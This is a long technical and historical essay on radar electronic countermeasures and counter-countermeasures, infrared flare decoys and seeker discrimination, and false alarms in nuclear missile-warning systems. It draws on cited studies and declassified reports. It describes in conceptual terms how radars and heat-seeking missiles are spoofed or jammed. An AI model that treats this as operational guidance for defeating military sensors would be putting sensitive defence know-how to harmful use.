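The remaining attacks make the signal appear to come from the wrong place. Two aircraft within the same beam can jam alternately, so the antenna swings between them. A jammer can also transmit with a polarisation, or at a frequency slightly off the radar's own, for which the radar's beams no longer match each other. In the cross-eye technique, an aircraft sends the radar's pulses back from two antennas so that the waves cancel around the radar. This distorts the wavefront and makes the radar misjudge the aircraft's direction. Masters lists cross-eye as effective in the chapter on ECM but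 as "only marginally effective" in the one on ECCM. The two judgements may differ because the technique is difficult to do well, since the two signals must stay precisely matched while the aircraft manoeuvres.

### Protecting the range gate

Tracking radars also have to follow a target's distance. Once a radar has estimated when the next echo will arrive, it excludes most interference by accepting signals only during a short interval around that time, called the range gate. The radar moves the gate as the target moves.

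Range-gate pull-off is a form of spoofing that leads the gate away from the real echo. The aircraft's repeater first returns each pulse as quickly as it can, so that a stronger copy overlaps the real echo and the gate follows the copy. It then delays each copy slightly more than the one before. Every extra microsecond makes the target seem 150 m farther away. When the gate has moved far enough, the repeater switches off, leaving the gate empty. The radar has to search for the target again, and the repeater can start over.

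Even a quick repeater takes a moment to respond, so the front of the real echo arrives just before the copy. A radar with leading-edge tracking follows that front instead of the strongest part of the return. The repeater can counter this with a cover pulse, timed from the previous radar pulse to begin before the real echo and end after it. This requires predicting when the next radar pulse will arrive, which the repeater cannot do reliably if the radar varies the interval between its pulses at random.

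Designers can also make the radar reject targets that move in impossible ways. If the radar does not track anything that accelerates at more than 9 g, about the limit for a fighter, a repeater cannot drag the gate away at once. But the repeater can still move the gate 1.5 km in about six seconds without exceeding that limit, so the limit mainly delays the jammer.

In a stronger check, the radar compares the target's speed calculated from its change in distance with the speed calculated from its Doppler shift. If a false target appears to recede 300 metres a second faster than the aircraft, its frequency should differ from that of the aircraft's echo by 20 kHz for a radar with a wavelength of 3 cm. A repeater that only delays the pulse fails this test, but a better one also shifts the frequency to match.

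### Digital radio-frequency memory

In 1981 Masters wrote that a coherent false signal, one whose phase keeps in step with the radar's from pulse to pulse as a real echo's does, was still difficult to produce. Repeaters of the time had memories that preserved a pulse's frequency during the delay. But radars that added pulses in phase or measured the Doppler shift precisely could often reject the copies because their phases did not keep in step.

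Digital radio-frequency memory made that defence much weaker. It measures the incoming wave many millions of times a second, stores the measurements as numbers and turns them back into a wave whenever the operator wants. The stored numbers do not deteriorate, whereas an analogue loop that recirculates a pulse adds noise on each pass. The copy keeps the original's phase. The jammer can give it any delay, a matching Doppler shift, or both, and can produce many false targets from one pulse.

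The change mattered most for radars that use pulse compression. These send a long pulse whose frequency changes in a known pattern, and the receiver compresses the echo into a short, strong one. For a pulse that lasts 10 microseconds and sweeps through 10 MHz, the echo gains a factor of about 100 over noise. An accurate copy of the pulse gets the same gain, so a spoofer needs about a hundredth of the power that a noise jammer would need to produce an equally strong signal after compression.

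If the frequency sweeps steadily, the spoofer can also shift the frequency of its copy by a fixed amount. ElAyadi and Ibrahim point out that this makes the compressed copy come out before the real echo. In the example, a shift of 1 MHz in the right direction moves the false target 150 m closer to the radar, which a delay alone could not do.

Radar designers still had some defences, because a memory can replay only pulses it has already received. If the radar changes its frequency or pattern unpredictably with each pulse, old copies no longer match and the spoofer has to copy the current pulse. The spoofer can then put false targets only behind itself, apart from small shifts like the one just described. The copy also still arrives slightly after the front of the real echo. But these defences depend on timing and unpredictability, and designers could no longer assume that a signal with the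 right phase was an echo.

### Johnston's improvement factor

With so many techniques available, designers wanted to know how much each one was worth. The radar engineer S. L. Johnston introduced the ECCM improvement factor, which compares the ECM power an enemy needs with and without a technique:

EIF = 10 log₁₀ (power needed with the ECCM / power needed without it)

Both powers must have the same effect on the radar. In the burn-through example, an enemy who covers the whole 100 MHz needs a hundred times as much power to hide the aircraft at a given distance, so agility has an improvement factor of 20 decibels. *Comments on "An approximate improvement factor expression in terms of interference spectrum"* (Johnston, 1995) notes that the measure entered the IEEE/ANSI standard radar definitions.

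ElAyadi and Ibrahim object that the ECCM improvement factor rates one ECCM device, or several in a row, and not the whole radar. A more powerful transmitter or a higher antenna gain makes a radar harder to jam, but neither counts as an ECCM device, so neither has an improvement factor. In newer radars, much of the protection also comes from the general design, with no separate part that an engineer could switch off to compare the radar with and without it.

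The keynote speaker at an October 1990 symposium held by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group, made a similar argument. He headed the electronics division at the German procurement office, and he said that resistance to ECM depended increasingly on the design of the whole system and could not be added afterwards. *Electronic Counter-Counter Measures for Avionics Sensors and Communication Systems*, AGARD's 1991 record of the meeting, also includes his complaint that equipment lasted more than 20 years while the conditions it faced changed much faster. He wanted designers to make more use of software, which they could modify later, and he thought that only simulation could show the interactions between complicated ECM and ECCM.

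The definition is also limited because a technique has a separate improvement factor for every attack. Changing frequency between groups of pulses gives 20 decibels against noise across the whole band, but under 8 against a jammer that retunes in a millisecond, by ElAyadi and Ibrahim's formula. A similar formula of theirs gives about 10 decibels against an enemy who takes six minutes of a one-hour mission to learn the order of the frequencies. Monopulse is nearly immune to the inverse-gain repeater but gives no comparable protection against noise that hides a target's distance.

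ElAyadi and Ibrahim treat the three attacks on agility as equally likely and average the advantages, which here gives a factor of 39, or about 16 decibels. That average would be reasonable if the attacks came at random, but an enemy who has all three kinds of jammer will use the one that works best, so the radar can count on only 8 decibels. If the enemy builds a jammer that retunes in a tenth of a millisecond, the factor falls below 2 decibels, even though the radar hasn't changed.

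ElAyadi and Ibrahim prefer to rate the whole radar. They build on Nengjing's 1985 measure of resistance to noise jamming, which multiplies average transmitted power, time spent on the target, bandwidth and antenna gain. A buyer can use the resulting figure to compare very different radars without first specifying an enemy. ElAyadi and Ibrahim add scores for particular ECCM features. Johnston published a long list of objections to Nengjing's formulas. They accept some of these, but also call Johnston "completely biased" towards the traditional method of calculating detection ranges in a specified environment.

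The traditional method needs far more data, and its results apply only to the jammers the analyst included. But knowing how the results depend on the jammer helps someone decide whether a radar will work. A general score can be used to rank two radars without showing that both will fail against a jammer the enemy already owns.

### The SA-6 and the war of October 1973

Aircraft depend on their own ECM in the same way, and it can fail when the enemy introduces a new radar. *Time* magazine reported such a case from the Suez Canal, apparently in the summer of 1970. Israel had lost three Phantom fighters in three weeks to SA-2 missiles that used new frequencies. According to *Time*, the aircraft's jammers could not detect those frequencies, and the pilots, who trusted the jammers, did not take evasive action in time.

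By 1973 Israel had dealt with the SA-2 so well that it was little threat, according to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975). But in 1972 and 1973 Egypt and Syria acquired 25 battalions of a newer missile, the SA-6, and Israel had no ECM against it. The Arab air defences also operated in so many frequency bands that no fighter could have carried enough equipment to jam them all.

The war began on 6 October, and Israeli losses were heaviest in the first days.

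| Front and dates in October | Israeli aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian front, 6 to 13 | 43 | 1,541 (strikes only) | 2.8% |
| Egyptian front, 6 to 9 | 32 | 1,897 (all kinds) | 1.7% |
| Egyptian front, 10 to 24 | 19 | about 6,500 (all kinds) | 0.3% |

The 43 aircraft on the Syrian front include six Mirages that were not on strike missions. Excluding them, the loss rate for strikes was 2.4%.

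The evidence that the missing ECM caused these losses is weaker than it looks. Of the 109 aircraft that Israel lost in the war, 40 fell to the larger missiles and 31 to guns, and the CIA does not separate the SA-6 from the SA-2 and SA-3. Egypt had about 130 missile battalions and Syria only about 37, yet the loss rate over Syria was three times as high. The CIA attributes this to the situation on the ground, which forced Israeli pilots to take greater risks there. On the Egyptian front, losses fell sharply once the Israelis stopped attacking the heavily defended bridges over the canal. On the worst day of the 1967 war, when the Arab defences were rudimentary, Israel lost aircraft on 3.9% of sorties, a higher rate than on any day on the Egyptian front in 1973. The CIA concludes that electronic warfare made no major difference to the outcome.

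The new missiles harmed Israel's bombing more than its aircraft. Pilots found they could cope if they stayed above 10,000 feet. At that height they were out of reach of the guns, their ECM and tactics worked well enough against the SA-2 and SA-3, and they could see an SA-6 launch early enough to dodge the missile. Flying high protected them where ECM could not, but it made their bombing much less accurate, and they almost entirely gave up strafing and napalm.

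Arab pilots were also unprepared for Israel's radar-guided missiles. Its American-made Hawk missiles shot down 22 aircraft in 32 engagements. The CIA attributes this to well-trained Israeli crews and the attackers' poor tactics and lack of ECM.

At sea, Israel had prepared for the Styx, a Soviet anti-ship missile that finds its target by radar. Three of the four fired at the Israeli destroyer *Elath* in 1967 had hit, as had eight of nine fired in a war between India and Pakistan. In response, Israel built small, fast missile boats and worked out a drill for them. The crew used a receiver to detect when an enemy radar was searching for them. When a missile came within 10 to 15 km, they fired rockets that spread chaff across its path and turned the boat straight towards it to give its radar the smallest possible target.

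In October 1973 Egyptian and Syrian boats fired about 50 Styx missiles, and none hit. ECM was not the only reason, because the crews made the missiles easier to defeat by firing from the maximum range of 24 nautical miles and then running for harbour. But the drop from 11 hits in 13 earlier shots to none in 50 is far too large to be chance, and anyone who had judged the Styx by its earlier record would have expected about 40 hits.

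## How infrared sensors were designed to reject flares, 1950s to the present

Heat-seeking missiles developed alongside radar-guided ones. White dates their first combat use to 24 September 1958, when Taiwan's Sabre jets fired American Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s. The Soviet Union soon built a close copy, the Atoll. In these missiles, the sensor, called the seeker, is the part that needs ECCM. It has a few seconds to tell one small hot object from others, some of which an enemy has put there, so its designers face much the same problem as the designers of a warning receiver.

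American researchers considered decoys for heat-seeking missiles before the Sidewinder existed. *Nonelectronic Countermeasures for Infrared Guided Missiles* (Saunders, Smith and Fox, 1950) discusses how to protect ships from falling bombs that home on heat. It argues that any missile able to home on a target would follow a decoy that was slightly smaller than the target, gave a somewhat stronger signal and lay within the missile's field of view. The decoy's designer therefore did not need to know how the enemy's missile worked. This is true of a seeker that responds only to the strength of the radiation, but later seekers also measured other things.

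### The spinning reticle

Early seekers had a telescope that focused the scene onto a reticle, a spinning disk with clear and opaque parts, in front of a single detector. In the simplest design, half the disk was clear, so radiation from an object to one side of the centre got through for half of each turn. The seeker used this timing to determine which way to move.

Designers then replaced the clear half with narrow spokes, each about as wide as the image of a distant aircraft. The turning spokes chop the aircraft's radiation into rapid pulses, while a sunlit cloud covers several spokes at once and produces a nearly steady signal. An electronic filter that passes only the rapid pulses removes most of the cloud's signal. This first discriminator relied on size, so it could not reject a flare, which is as small as an engine.

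A seeker with one detector cannot separate two small sources. It follows a point between them, closer to the brighter one. If the aircraft has intensity A and a flare at distance d from it has intensity F, that point lies Fd/(A + F) from the aircraft. A flare four times as bright as the aircraft moves the point 80% of the way to the flare. As the flare falls behind, the seeker turns with it until the aircraft leaves the seeker's field of view. According to White, most infrared missiles cannot search for a target again after launch.

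To work, a flare has to outshine the aircraft while the two are still close together, and keep burning until the aircraft is out of the missile's view. It also has to fit into a small tube. The most common US Navy size is about 15 cm long and 3.6 cm wide. An object that small can outshine a jet engine only if it is extremely hot, so flare makers burned magnesium with Teflon. A report by the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (1974) describes flights that tested standard American flares against real Atoll missiles as well as American Falcons.

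A flashing lamp on the aircraft could also deceive these seekers, because they viewed the aircraft throughout each turn of the reticle and so received every false signal the lamp sent. Designers responded with conical scan, borrowed from radar. An aircraft well off the centre line then drops out of view for part of each scan, which is when the seeker would have to receive the lamp's signal to be pushed away.

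In one American test programme in the early 1970s, a jammer on a drone made 17 conical-scan Redeye missiles miss. The testers switched the jammer off for the 18th shot, and the missile hit. The jammer worked, but White calls Redeye a poor test case. The missiles missed widely because the jammer overloaded a circuit that only Redeye had. Later conical-scan missiles missed less often and by smaller distances.

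### Comparing two colours

Because flares have to be so hot, their radiation has a different mix of wavelengths from an aircraft's. By Planck's law, the radiation from each square centimetre of an ideal surface is proportional to

1 / [λ⁵ (e^(14,388/λT) − 1)]

where λ is the wavelength in micrometres and T the temperature in kelvin. Jackman (2011), in *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures*, a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in Britain, puts a conventional flare at around 2,000 K. At that temperature a surface radiates about 5 times as strongly at 2.3 micrometres as at 4.5. Metal at 800 K, a plausible temperature for hot engine parts, radiates only about 0.6 times as strongly at the shorter wavelength. A seeker that measures both bands can compare the two ratios. A bigger flare of the same kind does not help, since its size changes both measurements equally.

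Flare makers therefore needed a cooler decoy, but cooler surfaces radiate less. At 4.5 micrometres, a surface at 800 K gives off about a fourteenth as much radiation as one of the same size at 2,000 K, so the cooler decoy needs about fourteen times the area to be equally bright. Thin wafers that react with air and spread into a cloud can supply that area from a small package. White notes that such materials are usually less intense than ordinary flares and that their output varies with altitude and airspeed. These materials suit aircraft that are not very bright in the infrared.

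Some seekers compare infrared with ultraviolet instead. An ordinary flare emits both, while a jet emits hardly any ultraviolet, so the seeker rejects any source that is bright in both. Flare makers responded with "spectral" flares, whose composition gives them a spectrum closer to an aircraft's.

### Rise time and motion

A flare reaches full brightness in well under a second, much faster than an engine's brightness normally changes, so a seeker can use the sudden rise to identify it. Making the flare brighten more gradually removes this clue, but the flare slows sharply in the airstream and may leave the seeker's view before it is bright enough to attract the missile. Proietti, in an article for the online encyclopaedia Emsopedia, describes these as conflicting requirements for flare designers.

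Rise time is weak evidence by itself, and according to White, seekers use it mainly to trigger another test. That test often checks motion, because an aircraft keeps flying forward while a flare drops back and down. In one technique, which Jackman calls track-angle bias, the seeker stops tracking when it detects the jump in signal, turns its view forward for a moment and then resumes tracking. If the flare has fallen far enough behind, only the aircraft remains in view.

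Flare makers countered this technique with streamlined flares that slow down less, and with flares that have a small rocket motor and fly forward with the aircraft. The technique also fails when the missile approaches from directly behind or ahead, because the flare and the aircraft stay almost in line and turning the view forward does not separate them.

### Jackman's simulated missiles

Jackman tested these ideas with CounterSim, a simulation program from Chemring Countermeasures, a flare manufacturer that also funded the research. The simulated fast jet flew straight and level at an altitude of 1 km. Jackman placed a shoulder-fired missile at ten distances in each of 24 directions, for 240 engagements per case. When the jet used flares, it released one from each side after the missile came within 1.5 km.

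| Seeker | Escapes without flares | Escapes with flares |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning reticle, no ECCM | 19% | 100% |
| Conical scan, no ECCM | 11% | 100% |
| Spinning reticle, track-angle bias | – | 53% |
| Conical scan, track-angle bias | – | 47% |
| Spinning reticle, two colours | 23% | 38% |
| Conical scan, two colours | 20% | 34% |

Flares were completely effective against the seekers without ECCM, but raised the escape rate by only about 15 percentage points against the two-colour ones. Each percentage is a share of evenly spaced positions, but the person who fires the missile can choose where to stand. Seekers with track-angle bias hit the jet mostly when it was crossing the missile's line of sight. Someone who knew this would wait for a crossing shot, so an average escape rate of about half overstates the protection that flares give.

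In shots from directly behind, flares with a quarter of the normal intensity unexpectedly worked best against the two-colour conical-scan seeker. Jackman attributes this to the seeker's ECCM, which used intensity in its signal processing and was designed around the standard flare.

Flares released around the moment of launch protected the jet from most directions, even against seekers with ECCM, but flares released when the missile was close often failed. Crews rarely know when someone is about to fire. A transport carrying 300 flares could release them continuously over dangerous ground, but at two flares every two seconds it would run out in five minutes.

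### Rosette scanning and Glover's seven trials

The next generation of seekers moved a very small field of view across the scene in overlapping loops, like the petals of a flower. This rosette scan shows the aircraft and the flare as separate sources, so the seeker no longer has to follow a point between them. It also leaves a jamming lamp little time to affect the seeker, because the detector points at the aircraft for only a fraction of each scan.

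Glover, Richardson and Barlow, in *Modelling Fast Jet Infrared Countermeasures* (2020), simulated a rosette seeker that used ultraviolet to reject flares. They also used CounterSim, and one of them worked for Chemring. Their target was an F/A-18 fighter flying at 200 metres a second. They simulated 924 engagements, one for every combination of 11 altitudes, 7 directions and 12 distances, and counted a missile as a hit if it passed within 2 metres of the aircraft.

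| Trial | What the aircraft did | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 29.98% |
| 2 | Released one ordinary flare | 50.00% |
| 3 | Released one spectral flare | 72.08% |
| 4 | Released one spectral flare later, on a shorter-range warning | 96.97% (invalid) |
| 5 | Released one spectral flare and climbed steeply | 97.40% |
| 6 | Released two spectral flares, one with delayed ignition, and climbed steeply | 98.91% |
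| 7 | Released five ordinary flares in quick succession | 97.19% |

Earlier studies had found ordinary flares almost useless against this kind of seeker, so the results of trials 2 and 7 were a surprise. Just after release, the flare and the aircraft are so close together that they form one spot, bright in both infrared and ultraviolet. The seeker classifies the whole spot as a flare and rejects the aircraft with it, an effect Glover and colleagues call masking. In trial 7, more flares maintained this combined spot until the aircraft was out of the seeker's view. The flares defeated the ECCM by triggering it, so they did not have to imitate an aircraft.

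The size of the masking effect is uncertain. CounterSim gave the flare's trail too little ultraviolet, so the simulated seeker sometimes classified the trail as an aircraft. The researchers worked around this by making the flare dimmer. They think masking might prove even more effective in a better model, but they had not compared the results with real firings. They also left out weather, atmospheric losses and noise.

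Trial 4 shows that a simulation can have an error that cannot be seen from its results. The researchers reduced the warning receiver's range from 6 km to 3 km so that the flare would be released later, and escapes rose from 72% to 97%. They then found that the program had not modelled the blind region that a less sensitive receiver would have. The result therefore applied to a receiver that could detect every missile and also pick the best moment to respond.

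Engineers can use simulations like these to compare many tactics under identical conditions and to find mechanisms, such as masking, that are worth testing in the air. The simulations cannot give a pilot's chance of surviving a particular missile, because neither seeker model represents a seeker in service. Jackman says the thesis's results "may or may not be indicative of real life". Engineers can also carry a real seeker on a test aircraft and point it at real flares. This avoids errors in modelling the scene, but the seeker doesn't close on its target as it would in flight, so White expects testers to make increasing use of such measurements to check simulations.

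### Imaging seekers and lasers

An imaging seeker uses an array of detectors to produce a picture, and software can recognise an aircraft in the picture by its shape. A flare looks like a bright point with a trail. A cloud of burning wafers is broader and imitates an aircraft better, but it still lacks wings and a fuselage. Jackman reports that the United States cancelled an imaging version of its Stinger missile in 2001, and that such seekers were very expensive. White expected cheaper arrays and processors to make imaging the main trend, and thought aircraft might need to use decoys and jammers together.

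The newest jammers aim a narrow laser beam at the missile. They can overwhelm a seeker that has one detector and a reticle, but Caplan (2014), in *IR imaging seekers may be very resistant to laser jamming*, found that imaging seekers could probably keep tracking. Caplan, a consultant on infrared countermeasures, modelled how laser light scatters across the array and gives two reasons:

- The glare does not fill the whole picture, so parts of the aircraft may remain visible at its edges.
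- The glare is brightest in the middle and fades outwards, so the seeker can find the laser by following the brightness. The laser is on the aircraft, which cannot keep the beam on the missile and leave its field of view at the same time.

Current jammers use a few watts, and Caplan estimates that damaging the detectors would take 100 watts or more. White is more hopeful that stronger lasers will work against imaging missiles, but says they need much more testing. Caplan's result comes from a model and example images, and real seekers may handle glare worse than in the model. But defenders can hardly know in advance what software a seeker uses, and the seeker's owner can easily change that software. Stinger already had a version with reprogrammable ECCM before its imaging version was cancelled.

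### What it cost to imitate an aircraft

White concludes that "all missiles can (eventually) be countered" and that all countermeasures can eventually be defeated, so time and cost are what matter. The history of flares supports this. Each discriminator was useful for as long as its feature was hard to fake. Rise time was easy to fake because a maker could slow the ignition, though this somewhat reduced the flare's performance. Temperature was harder because a cooler decoy needed much more area. Combining features makes faking harder still, since a decoy that matches an aircraft's colour, speed and shape at once begins to need an engine and wings.

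White proposes that the aircraft release several different decoys, because the crew does not know which seeker is approaching and one of the decoys may exploit that seeker's weakness. Carrying them takes up space and weight that the aircraft could use for other things.

Even a temporary advantage can matter greatly. The Afghan resistance first used SA-7b shoulder-fired missiles against Soviet aircraft. These had no ECCM, and flares could easily defeat them. In 1986 the United States supplied Stingers. According to White, heavy losses forced Soviet aircraft to fly at night or too high to bomb accurately, and the Soviet Union sped up its work on flares only after that.

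### Telling a missile from the sun, fires and gunfire

An aircraft that holds its flares until a missile is fired needs a warning receiver to detect the launch. The sun is the easiest source of false alarms to exclude. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs nearly all sunlight in a narrow ultraviolet band, called "solar-blind", so near the ground the band is dark even in daylight and a burning rocket motor stands out.

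Air scatters ultraviolet, which shortens the receiver's range, and ozone over cities shortens it further. At high altitude there is less ozone overhead to block the sun's ultraviolet, and an aircraft with an afterburner dazzles its own receiver. Infrared carries farther and can reveal a missile's hot body after the motor stops, but many more things emit it. A receiver can compare several infrared bands to pick out the strong emission of hot carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust.

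The receiver cannot exclude fires and gunfire by colour alone, because both involve hot gas. A muzzle flash lasts only a few thousandths of a second, while a missile's motor burns for seconds, so the receiver can ignore brief signals. The motor often produces a strong boost followed by a weaker sustaining phase. A fire also persists, but unlike an approaching missile, it usually changes bearing as the aircraft flies past.

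The rate of brightening separates them further. The received intensity E is proportional to 1/R², where R is the distance. If the source is steady and the distance shrinks at a speed v, E grows at a rate of 2vE/R. The time to impact, R/v, is therefore

time to impact = 2E / (rate of increase of E)

The receiver can calculate the time to impact from the rate of brightening, without knowing the distance. A missile 2 km away that closes at 500 metres a second brightens by 50% a second at first, which gives 4 seconds. A fire 2 km ahead of a helicopter flying at 70 metres a second brightens by only 7% a second, which gives 29 seconds. But a flickering fire can briefly brighten as fast as a missile, so the receiver has to use some of the few seconds available to check which it is.

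False alarms use up flares. A typical Navy installation has two or more blocks of 30 cartridges. If an aircraft has 60 flares and releases four at each warning, fifteen false alarms leave it with none. An enemy who could easily trigger the warning receiver could empty the dispensers before firing a missile. A receiver that waits for more evidence wastes fewer flares but releases them later, and Jackman found that flares released late often fail against seekers with ECCM.

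Hiding a real missile is harder than briefly imitating one. The missile needs some kind of motor, and if it does not keep a nearly constant bearing, it has to take a longer path. But these features vary with the type of missile. One fired from another aircraft can burn out its motor miles away and coast the rest of the way, so the receiver has to detect its warm body instead. White judged in 2012 that existing receivers, designed for missiles fired from the ground, were inadequate for this.

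Testing is difficult because nobody fires live missiles at a crewed aircraft. According to White, engineers record ordinary backgrounds with real sensors but no missile, and fire a limited number of missiles at a cable car or a raised platform. They then fly the installed system with a crew to check for false alarms, again without a launch, and use simulation to combine the results. This produces many recordings of harmless scenes and few of real launches, so a detector trained on them has the same imbalance in its training data.

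## Missile warning and its false alarms, 1960 to 2026

Crews of national warning systems have watched many real launches since 1960, but none was a nuclear attack on their own country. Everything they know about apparent nuclear attacks comes from false alarms. The table lists six of the best documented.

| Date | Cause | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A radar in Greenland detected the rising moon | More than 20 minutes | The computer predicted no impact points |
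| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data reached live displays | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| 6 March 1980 | A switch in the wrong position passed test data as real | About 4 minutes | Everyone knew of the test |
| 3 June 1980 | A failed chip changed zeros to twos | 32 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| 6 June 1980 | The same fault | 17 minutes | The same comparison |
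| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites probably detected reflected sunlight | Some minutes | The duty officer's judgement |

The causes of the false alarms include natural signals, human error, random faults and systematic faults. Safety engineers distinguish random faults, in which hardware breaks down at an unpredictable time, from systematic faults, which are design errors that cause a failure whenever particular conditions occur. Most of the alarms required more than one of these causes.

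### The moon over Greenland

The US Air Force drew up its requirement for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) within weeks of the launch of Sputnik in 1957. It wanted three groups of huge radars, in Greenland, Alaska and Britain. According to Ray's declassified Air Force study, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force also required ECCM and the rejection of false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960.

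Each radar at Thule transmitted two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile would climb through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path. On 5 October the rising moon entered the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper. This set off the highest level of alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado.

An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from a missile 4,600 km away takes 0.03 seconds. A radar that measures every echo's delay from its latest pulse will therefore place the moon much closer than it is. The moon's slow climb was a clue that it was not a missile, because a missile 3,000 km away rising at 3 km a second would have passed from one radar fan to the other in about a minute. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predicted impact points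 followed.

*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more alarming version, in which the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Ray does not mention this figure. If a computer did calculate it, the calculation can only have covered the explanations its programmers had considered, which evidently did not include the moon.

Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which might have helped. The original plan included tracking radars, which could follow a suspicious object and so reduce false alarms, but the Air Force had postponed them to save money. Thule got its first one in 1961.

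Later false alarms came from electrical interference, caused by vehicles near the antennas and by test equipment used on the receivers. Others came from satellites and their fragments, which crossed both fans just as missiles would. Engineers fitted suppressors to the vehicles, moved the test equipment into shielded rooms and filtered out the moon and the satellites. Correcting one cause at a time works well against natural causes, which do not adapt to the corrections, but an enemy can exploit such a filter. If it discards everything in orbit, for example, it will also discard a weapon that an enemy has put into orbit before attacking.

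The Air Force was slower to deal with jamming. It had asked for ECCM in 1957, among the project's first requirements, but the system entered service without enough of it. The Air Force's air defence command requested ten specific improvements, at a cost of over $40 million, only after tests in the summer of 1961. By May 1962 engineers had installed three quick ones for $160,000: a noise monitor, a test-target generator and an ECM simulator. Judging by their names, these did more to help crews notice jamming and practise for it than to help the radar resist it. The Air Force expected to finish the rest in 1966.

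### Test data on live displays

By 1979 the United States had infrared satellites as well as radars. NORAD's computers combined the data from both and sent the results to other command posts, including the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. On 9 November, screens at these command posts falsely showed a mass Soviet attack.

Most accounts of NORAD's false alarm of November 9, 1979, blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a commentary on declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test, and its output somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

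Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute because they received some sensor data directly. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown says officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation, in *November 9, 1979*, gives the time from the first test data to NORAD's assessment as eight minutes.

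In response, the United States launched ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had better information, but he also had a reason to sound reassuring.

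Brown also told Carter that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data appeared as real data on two consecutive days. *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) gives the Pentagon's explanations. On 5 March, software at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March, staff at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position after a mistake in Colorado. The new precautions did limit the harm, because the testers had told all the users 72 hours before the second test and everyone recognised the error at once.

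### The chip that wrote twos

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 an integrated circuit in the computer that prepared them began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, SAC's screen showed two missiles and soon 200. Within two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display that day, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific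 took off before officers ended the alarm.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the officers had three reasons for disbelieving their screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's display received its data by another route and stayed clear throughout, but nobody there could see what NORAD was sending to everyone else.

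Engineers installed a program to catch the error, then ran the system in the same configuration to try to find the error's source. On 6 June the false missile warnings returned, the program failed to stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The investigators blamed the 46-cent circuit. But according to the National Security Archive, Brown admitted that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was never quite certain.

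Even if the chip failed at random, its failure could raise an alarm only because of systematic faults. Designers had given line checks and attack warnings the same format and had left out a check on outgoing messages. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) likewise attributes the failures of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and insufficient software checks.

NORAD changed the message format and added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. This detects nearly all accidental changes made after the first calculation, but it doesn't protect against deliberate forgery, because an enemy able to insert a false message could also calculate the matching number.

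### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

There is much less official evidence about the best-known Soviet case. According to UPI (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was at a control centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when he received several warnings that satellites appeared to have detected American Minuteman missiles in flight. He judged the warnings false and reported them as such.

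The usual explanation is that sunlight happened to reflect off high clouds toward the satellites. If so, the cause was a natural signal that the designers had failed to exclude, as with the moon in 1960. Petrov later said he had distrusted the new system and thought that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the American interior, so at first he had no second sensor to consult.

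That reasoning was sound when the alarm was accidental, but an enemy could exploit it. An attacker who knew that officers would dismiss warnings of a small attack could fire a few missiles first, perhaps at the command posts.

### Whether an enemy caused any of the alarms

No published evidence shows that an enemy deliberately caused any of these alarms. Investigators found accidental causes for the American ones, although in two cases they could not reproduce the failure they blamed at will.

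The simulated attack of 1979 most resembled a deliberate deception, because people had designed the data to look real. Brown wrote that NORAD's operators could not immediately recognise it as false. The stray twos in the missile counts of June 1980 made no sense as an attack and differed from one command post to another. A forger would try to make the data plausible and consistent across command posts. If that succeeded, operators could expose the forgery only by comparing the data with the sensors.

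The public record is also small and incomplete. NORAD kept no records of errors by its computers and communications equipment until June 1980, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 for decades. GAO found in 1985 that false events at NORAD had not stopped. Even if deception happened at random, a handful of cases would give little evidence of how common it was. If a third of all serious false alarms were deliberate, six independent cases would still include no deliberate ones about 9% of the time (0.667⁶ ≈ 0.088).

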